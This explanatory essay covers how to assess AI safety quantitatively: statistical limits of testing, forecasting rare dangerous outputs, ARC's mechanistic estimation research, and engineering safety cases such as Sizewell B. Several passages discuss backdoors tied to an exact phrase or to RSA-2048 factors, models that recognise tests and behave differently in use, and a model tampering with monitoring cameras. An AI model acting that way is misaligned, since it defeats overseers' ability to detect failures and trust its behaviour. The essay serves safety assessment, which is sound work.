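This is relevant to AI because developers often add filters to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, then both fail on the same case at most once in n² cases. They suggest this might apply to several models that screen for malicious inputs. But those models may have learned from similar data, in which case a prompt that gets past one will probably get past others. To claim the n² figure, a developer would need evidence about how often the models fail together.

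Combining test results with prior knowledge of the system doesn't justify the aviation claim either. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no particular view of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior belief. In the paper's examples, an assessor who concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure must have put that chance at 46% or more before the test, so the test adds at most four percentage points.

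Certifiers have adapted to these limits. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote relied on good engineering practice and set no failure probability for software, because no method could establish one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide separate protection. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

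The smallest risk that testing can show depends on how much testing is possible, so neither one in 10,000 nor any other figure is a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set one. Faster computers have made much more testing possible. Butler and Finelli had already allowed for systems that work slowly but are quick to test. A system that receives one input an hour, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 32 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second.

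Language models are also easy to test in bulk, since a developer can run many copies at once. At 100 million requests a day, 3 billion requests take a month. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that once developers can run enough tests, doubts about the testing equipment and the grading matter more. A month of results without failures supports a failure rate of one in a billion only if the assessor is almost certain that the grader works and that next month's requests will be similar.

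Bishop and colleagues quantify this kind of doubt. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and knows nothing else about it, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. With 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, that is just over 1%, almost all of it from the assessor's doubt. To claim a chance of failure of at most one in 1,000 from a bound of one in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that bound.

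### Combining tests with prior confidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few experts can honestly provide one. If they choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead, that choice can largely determine the result when testing finds no failures.

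Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system has no faults". Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the analyst reports the worst result that any of them gives.

Suppose the assessor has this 90% confidence, and the system then passes 10,000 independent tests. The analyst has to decide how to spread the remaining 10% across possible failure rates. A system that failed once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so the analyst rules that rate out. One that failed once in 100 million demands would have passed, but it adds very little risk. Bishop and colleagues' formula puts the worst case in between, at about one failure in 9,600 demands. Such a system has a 35% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

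Before the tests, the chance that the system is faulty and will pass is 10% × 35%, or 3.5%. The chance that it is fault-free, and so certain to pass, is 90%. After a clean run, the probability that it is faulty is therefore 3.5 ÷ 93.5, or 3.8%. Multiplying this by one in 9,600 gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in a million.

With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected failure probability after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), or about one in 10,000 here. The assessor's 90% confidence has reduced the figure 25-fold. The same formula shows how sensitive the result is to that number:

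| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 in a million |
| 90% | 4 in a million |
| 50% | 28 in a million |
| 10% | 110 in a million |
| Uniform prior instead | 100 in a million |

These figures are averages over everything the assessor considers possible, so they cannot be compared directly with the 95% limit of 3/n. They are conservative about everything except the assessor's stated belief. An assessor who states 99% when the evidence justifies only 90% gets a result ten times too low, and the mistake will not show up in the clean tests.

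The 90% needs evidence other than the same 10,000 tests. Bishop and colleagues suggest that it might be supported by arguing that the system's function is very simple, its design is simple too, and it has had some formal verification. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be fault-free after long use. If an assessor begins with no view of that fraction and n comparable systems have all turned out fault-free, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. Reaching 90% would take eight such systems, and reaching 99% would take 98. Such records are scarce, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had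 "proved" turned out to be false.

For a chatbot, 90% confidence in zero faults would be absurd, since users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. An assessor might still be 90% confident that the failure rate is below some threshold, but then testing can't bring the worst-case estimate below that threshold. Starting from 90% confidence in a rate below one in 2,000, Bishop and colleagues get a worst case of 5.4 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean trials, and further testing can't bring it below 5 in 10,000. The method is much better suited to a small gatekeeper program, like the one that controls the hospital's pump, because a proof can support real prior confidence that the program has no faults. The tests then check the physical system, including assumptions made in the proof.

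Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about one fatal accident per 92 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer needs only 69 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million, so the conservative method can require more miles than the standard calculation. Both require far more if people have died. For a slightly stricter target, and with 43 deaths on record, the standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

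Software updates add to the difficulty. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles before the company installs new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor no longer has direct confidence in the safety of the car now on the road. AI developers update their models often, so updates may be a bigger obstacle for them than the size of any single test.

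Salako and Muhammad stress that a worst-case prior is the worst case only for a particular claim. Suppose we want to know the chance that the system that passed 10,000 tests will fail at least once in the next million demands. With the prior from the worked example, the answer is 3.8%, which is the probability that the system is faulty. But a prior that puts the 10% on a failure rate of about one in 200,000 gives 9.5%, because a system with that failure rate would almost certainly pass the tests and almost certainly fail in the next million demands. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim always gives an optimistic answer.

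Incomplete records can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger, or by not intervening when there is. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor doesn't know how many times it missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Logs that distinguish the two kinds of failure are hard to obtain, because after the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to simulate it, so the result depends partly on the simulator.

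### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The methods above count each test only as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model nearly always refuses may occasionally get a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability.

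Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more queries a model receives, the higher the maximum is likely to be. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest values follow one of three patterns. If the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, then in the tail:

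score exceeded by one query in n ≈ c + d × log n

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and d to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger n.

As a simplified example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and −1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the test may have produced none. The rule of three could not have given this forecast, because under that rule 1,000 clean tests imply only that at most 0.3% of requests get a dangerous answer.

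In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the forecasting method on between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 to predict, this rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed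 a given elicitation probability were more accurate, off by a factor of roughly six or seven on average.

For efficiency, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can word a dangerous answer in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5, but the elicitation probabilities were much higher to begin with, which leaves less room for error on this scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this with importance sampling, which samples likely failures more often and corrects for the resulting bias.

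A safety case could use such a forecast as an estimate but not as a bound. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and the method doesn't yet provide error bars. A developer could add a wide margin to allow for past errors, but those errors come from forecasts that extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating over six. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but checking this directly would require the enormous test the method is meant to avoid.

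The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, and so does a model that recognises tests. Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning of how close the model is to failing. This should work for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get closer to the worst one. It would give no warning of a backdoor that responds only to one exact phrase, because the elicitation probability of every other query could be zero.

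## The case for estimates drawn from a network's inner workings

Tests can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to one exact phrase, but the backdoor must still be somewhere in the model's weights. ARC therefore wants to use the weights to estimate how often a model will fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Such an estimate is called mechanistic, meaning that it is worked out from the network's internals and not from running the network on sampled inputs.

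Sampling would take too long to find very rare failures, and a proof has to bound even incidental interactions between the parts of a network. In ARC's example, one unit in an image network detects curves and passes a signal to a later curve detector. To guarantee anything about the later unit, a proof would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal. Researchers who study such networks usually assume no such unit exists until someone finds one, and ARC wants to turn this habit into a method.

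### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the assumption behind these estimates. If we know the average values of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, our best guess for the average of their product is:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The guess is provisional, and we should revise it if someone notices a connection.

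Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near 10,000 has about a one in nine chance of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold for about one number in 85, so we should expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. Small counts vary a lot by chance, and the estimate allows for that.

A heuristic estimate doesn't allow for structure that nobody has noticed. For example, treating primes as if they were randomly distributed predicts about as many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1 as of the form x and x + 2, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that noticing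 such structure will change the estimate. A regulator who received an estimate of "one in a billion" would therefore still need to know how likely it was to be overturned in this way.

The revisions are often modest. For example, all the known corrections to the twin prime estimate raise it by only about 30%. But for the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts that positive whole-number solutions almost certainly exist, with about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range. This would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but the real reason is that solutions are not independent of each other. One solution would generate infinitely many more, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, the estimated probability that any solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

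Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The same kind of argument, based on the presumption of independence, predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Mathematicians found some in 1988, disproving the conjecture. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Mathematicians have been looking for hidden structure in the whole numbers for centuries, which is a good reason to trust their heuristic estimates. Nobody has searched a newly trained network in this way. ARC would need an automatic search for structure thorough enough to replace those centuries of study.

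### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

ARC calls an estimate of this kind, together with the structure it takes into account, a heuristic explanation. To judge how good an explanation is, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation.

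ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits. An explanation can start with the final gate, an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could equally have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

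Where the original inputs enter the circuit, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none in the corresponding place. In later layers, both halves have NOT gates in the same places. As a result, the halves are slightly more likely to disagree, and an OR gate is more likely to output TRUE when its inputs disagree. This pattern involves 15 coincidences but raises the expected rate of TRUE only from 75% to 78%.

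Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so with both patterns, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, and the final output is always TRUE as well.

| What someone has noticed | Expected rate of TRUE | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
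|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 78% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation may be that the output is effectively random.

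The pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by only 0.08 bits, but the final step depended on it. ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks by gradient descent, the same method of small successive improvements used to train them. This search could easily miss a pattern that brings so little immediate benefit.

The accounting also needs some observed behaviour to explain. Here we could tell that the 107 bits left after the second step meant missing structure, because we knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE. If a model has never failed catastrophically, there are no such failures to compare the explanation with, so ARC has to hope that an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour will also cover the mechanisms behind rare failures.

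### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how these estimates might make a model safer. A detector, perhaps a team of other AI models, labels each output as catastrophic or not. Developers search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to produce them less often. This requires knowing the rate of catastrophic outputs, even when it is far too low to measure.

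Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone can see from the structure of the model and the inputs that the conditions are independent, the rate of catastrophes is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. These measurements would be rough, but even if each were ten times too low, the true rate would be only 10⁻¹⁵.

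The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose one input in ten million has a feature that triggers all three conditions at once. Each condition can still hold for exactly one input in a million, with the shared feature causing a tenth of those cases. The estimate is still 10⁻¹⁸, but the true rate is at least 10⁻⁷, 100 billion times higher. A model that receives 100 million requests a day would then average at least ten catastrophes a day, while the estimate implies one every 27 million years.

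The 3 million samples would probably not reveal the mistake, since there is a 74% chance that none of them contains the shared cause. With 30 million samples, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing it. But a shared cause with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly be missing from those too, and the estimate would still be wrong by a factor of a million. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written programs.

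In ARC's example, the conditions are known to be independent, apart from small random variation, because the structure is understood. ARC doesn't suggest assuming independence just because conditions look unrelated. An explanation that included the shared cause would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷. The example shows how much work a correct explanation could save, but the developer still has to check whether the explanation is correct.

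Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case in which overlooked structure eventually dominates. Fifteen balls start in the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. If we assume that the balls move independently and keep having fresh chances to collide, any tendency to be on the left disappears exponentially fast. But there is a tiny chance that all 15 start out moving almost parallel to the centre line, in separate lanes, so that they never collide and stay on the left for a long time. The chance that they are still there after t seconds is roughly proportional to 1/t¹⁵, which eventually exceeds anything that shrinks exponentially. The lanes make almost no difference to where the balls usually are, but over long periods they account for most of the remaining bias to the left, and safety cases are often about small effects like this.

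### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. If we average a network's output over n random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by n. ARC writes n as 1/ε², so the error to match is ε² times the variance.

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture. It states that for every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ or shorter, such that:

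E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Here x is the random input we average over, and c is a second random input called the context. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error of sampling. G must also be mechanistic, and it is allowed about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, which is 10,000 runs when ε is 0.01.

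The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, π could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it without using anything about how the network works. With a context of 100 random bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, one for each context. That is far too many for π to list, so π has to describe something general about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument leads us to expect that a network's average output is 0, but all 100 inputs we test give 1. Sampling would estimate the average at about 1. Unless it could explain the pattern, a mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs.

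ARC wants an estimate that good behaviour in tests can't improve by itself. Although 100 identical results are strong evidence, a model that recognises tests could produce them and behave differently in use. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and that G would give the right answer if it had that explanation.

An example shows why ARC thinks the principle is plausible. A circuit might seem as if it should output 1 half the time but actually do so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 samples. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can include this fact. If instead only the first ten input bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, π can identify those bits and G can check every combination in less time than the sampling takes.

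An estimator can match sampling's accuracy and still be useless for rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one in ten million inputs, and the estimator is given as much time as a million runs of the model. If it always answered zero, its squared error would be 10⁻¹⁴, while the expected squared error of sampling would be 10⁻¹³. A million runs would usually include no failures, so sampling would usually give zero too. ARC expects that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The safety application depends on this improvement, but ARC's most complete results so far are for random networks and similar random problems.

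### From a training run to an estimate

In June 2026, ARC published an account of the whole plan by one of its researchers. Software would monitor a model during training, record new structure in its weights, and turn this record into an explanation. An estimator would combine the explanation with a description of the expected inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The developer would then train the model to reduce that probability. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take no more than about as much computation as the training, which would roughly double the total computation at most.

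The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims for human understanding. An auditor couldn't judge the explanation by reading it, so confidence in it would have to come from the method's record on other networks or from a theorem about the method.

ARC wants to watch the training because studying the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights hid a backdoor in this way, studying them afterwards would not reveal it. A regulator that received only the finished model could not use ARC's method, because it would have no record of the training.

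ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into an explanation. It has spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour the training should reward. ARC also aims to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because the model has tampered with the cameras that monitor it. Nobody has managed to state this aim as a precise mathematical conjecture.

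### Objections and replies

An estimator needs a way to combine several explanations that each capture part of the truth. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to find a rule for this. They started from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

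They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the total is 78, but we could not have predicted this drop from the first estimate.

The idea was hard to turn into a usable rule. One version required the errors to average out over a class of similar problems. In a simple case with two partial estimates, Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the best weights for combining them is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. In another case, the combined estimate could be negative for a quantity that can't be negative, and a natural formula that avoided this violated the requirement on errors. They concluded that this version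 was inadequate, but they had no satisfactory replacement.

These results don't rule out good approximate estimates, and the 2024 paper gives a method that finds approximate weights quickly in some cases. ARC's later focus on matching sampling also lets it make progress on particular kinds of network without first solving the general problem. But a safety case would probably need many partial explanations of one model, and there is still no general rule for combining them.

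The choice of explanations can also mislead. If a quantity is the sum of many positive and negative terms, an explanation that works out only the positive ones will make the estimate too high. Surprise accounting helps in the search for good explanations by favouring short ones over long lists of calculations. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop a cherry-picked explanation from skewing the estimate. This matters if the developer seeking approval also supplies the explanation.

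Another problem, raised by a former ARC researcher, is that much of what a language model learns has no short explanation inside the network. A model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will not reveal a model that behaves well only to pass tests. Searching for a deeper explanation, however, can waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without having learned that gravity causes both, and the search could end up reconstructing Newton's theory.

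ARC's defenders reply that training involves a similar choice, since the model has to store some facts individually and derive others from general rules. An explanation built alongside training could follow the same division. According to the June 2026 account, the world, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often people ask for homework help, but it is less clear how ARC would separate facts about the world from the model's own strategies when the same weights store both.

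Someone could also make a trigger deliberately rare. ARC considers a model that acts catastrophically only if it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen as a challenge because it is so hard to factor. The model could recognise the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't produce them. Ordinary requests would almost never contain them, so even a correct estimate of the average failure rate would be practically zero. ARC argues that the search for dangerous inputs must therefore include kinds of input that nobody can generate. An estimator might then predict what the model would do with the factors without having them. ARC treats this as a requirement for a future method and doesn't yet have a method that meets it.

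An attacker could also train many versions of a model and keep one that fails unusually often by pure chance. The weights would contain no structure that explains the failures. Software that monitored the selection could record it, but the estimator would have to use the record without checking it. ARC accepts this because checking the record could multiply the computation by the size of the network. For a regulator, this means the software that monitors training has to be secure too.

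### How likely the programme is to work

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically, and answering questions about the models' behaviour that can't be answered by sampling.

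The estimate depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano puts at less than 50–50. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered, but they discovered them by hand, and gradient descent produces much more complicated ones.

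Christiano argues that a programme with a 10% chance of success is worth pursuing because there is also a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a reply to a reader, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining a set of very small ones called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

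## The case for structured argument: safety cases in engineering

Safety engineers split a safety claim into parts and support each part with whatever evidence suits it, so no single proof, test or estimate has to support the whole claim. The hospital needs several kinds of evidence because a proof about its gatekeeper program doesn't show whether the pump will start, and tests of the pump don't show how much water the hospital will use next winter. Someone still has to justify how the parts fit together, which usually takes judgement.

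Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A reactor's operator was responsible for its safety and had to convince inspectors it was safe before running it. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended a safety case for every installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Similar regulations for railways came in 1994, as the government was breaking up the national operator. The armed forces introduced their own regime in 2002, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec.

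These regulations set goals and left the means to the operator. For example, a platform's operator has to show that the risk from fire is low enough, whereas a prescriptive rule might require fire walls of a certain thickness. Setting goals suits new technology, for which nobody has written the rules yet, but it makes approval depend on the quality of the operator's argument.

### A safety case for the water tank

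Engineers usually describe a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim for the hospital might be that the water level will stay between 20 and 100 cm for the next year. Leaving aside the sensor, whose accuracy we can take as settled, three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper's rules keep the level in range if demand is at most 3 cm per minute and the pump obeys | A proof | 0.1% |
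| The pump obeys the gatekeeper all year | 3,000 test commands without a failure | 6% |
| Demand stays at or below 3 cm per minute all year | The judgement of an engineer who knows the building | 2% |

The 0.1% allows for a mistake in the proof or a difference between the installed program and the one in the proof. By the rule of three, the pump tests support a limit of one failure per 1,000 commands, with 95% confidence. If the gatekeeper overrules the network ten times a year, the chance of a failure in a year is at most 1%. If the assessors are willing to treat the confidence level as their own degree of belief, they add 5% for the possibility that the limit is wrong.

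The argument is that these claims are enough because the level can leave its range only if the proof is wrong, the pump doesn't follow its commands, or demand is too high. The chance that at least one of these happens is never more than the sum of their chances, even if they tend to occur together, so the total doubt is at most 8.1%. If they were independent, the total would be 8.0%, so the cautious assumption makes little difference here.

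If the hospital wants 95% confidence, the case fails. A better proof could reduce the doubt by at most 0.1 percentage points, but 4,600 pump tests without a failure would raise confidence in the pump's limit to 99% and reduce the total doubt to 4.1%.

There is still a mistake in the argument. The proof holds no matter what the network does, but the figure of ten interventions a year assumes that the network usually behaves well. If the gatekeeper had to step in every hour, it would send 8,760 commands a year, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean almost nine failures. The hospital could have the gatekeeper disconnect the network after the tenth intervention and call an engineer to run the pump by hand. But the engineer might make mistakes too, so the case would need another claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from aircraft, where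 a system that puts out fires among the electronics removes one hazard but adds another, because the system itself can fail.

Some kinds of evidence usually deserve more weight than others. In *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (1997) preferred proofs to statistics, numbers to qualitative descriptions, and direct evidence about a system to evidence about how its developers worked. The committee admitted that there are always counterexamples to this ranking. For instance, a proof that relies on the wrong demand figure is worth less than a good set of measurements.

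### Grading what nobody can prove

Someone has to set a requirement like the hospital's 95%. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) pointed out in a lecture that "how safe is safe enough" is a social question, not a scientific one. British law partly settles this by requiring operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Above an upper limit, no benefit can justify the risk. Below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Once the risk is very low, they no longer have to justify it in detail.

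Meeting a numerical target may therefore not be enough. Suppose a flood would cost the hospital £100,000, and a £500 float switch would cut the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 0.5%. The switch would save £500 a year on average, so the hospital should fit it even if the tank already meets its target.

The comparison is much harder for software because nobody can say how much another round of code review will reduce the failure rate. So regulators instead ask whether the developers followed accepted good practice.

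Engineers organise this practice around integrity levels. The safety standard IEC 61508 has four levels for systems that act on demand, each covering a tenfold range of failure probabilities. Level 1 covers from one failure in 100 demands to one in ten, and level 4 covers from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Engineers work out how reliable a function has to be, look up its level, and follow the practices the standard recommends for that level.

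Following every level 4 practice does not show that a team's software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing in 2011 that users of the standard still had not agreed on what such a team could claim. They argue that good practice mainly supports the belief that the software has no faults at all. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine this kind of belief with test results.

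Aviation software rules avoid the inference by giving no failure probability. The current standard, DO-178C, lists objectives such as checking the code against its requirements. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which need independent checking. Software at level D, three levels lower, has 26 objectives, 5 of which need independent checking. Aircraft makers still have to meet the one-in-a-billion target, but for design faults they argue from the quality of the process and calculate a rate only after a large fleet has flown for years. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as setting a target and then accepting a method that can't show it has been met, though they acknowledge that some people called their description a caricature.

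The record is nevertheless very good. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to build a system that met its safety requirements. The accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The record is good evidence for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each objective contributes. It also concerns conventional code, which engineers can read and trace back to requirements.

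### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. When a measurement such as the coolant temperature leaves its safe range, the system has to shut the reactor down and start emergency equipment. Four sets of computers process the signals and vote, so that one broken component can't disable the system. But all four run the same software, so a single fault in it could affect them all.

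The reactor needed protection that would fail at most once in 10 million demands. Nobody could show this for a single system, so the operator claimed one failure in 1,000 demands for the computers and one in 10,000 for a separate hard-wired backup with no software. Multiplying the two rates gives the required figure.

That step assumes that the systems fail independently and that the backup can handle every fault the computers might miss. Using different technologies makes independence more plausible. For two software systems, the Advisory Committee considered claims of complete independence unbelievable and suggested assuming that a second version improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. The backup's coverage was more doubtful, and The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that some of the government's advisers worried that it did not cover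 all possible faults. For a fault that only the computers could handle, the claimed failure probability would be one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the combined figure. The operator, Nuclear Electric, denied that the backup was inadequate.

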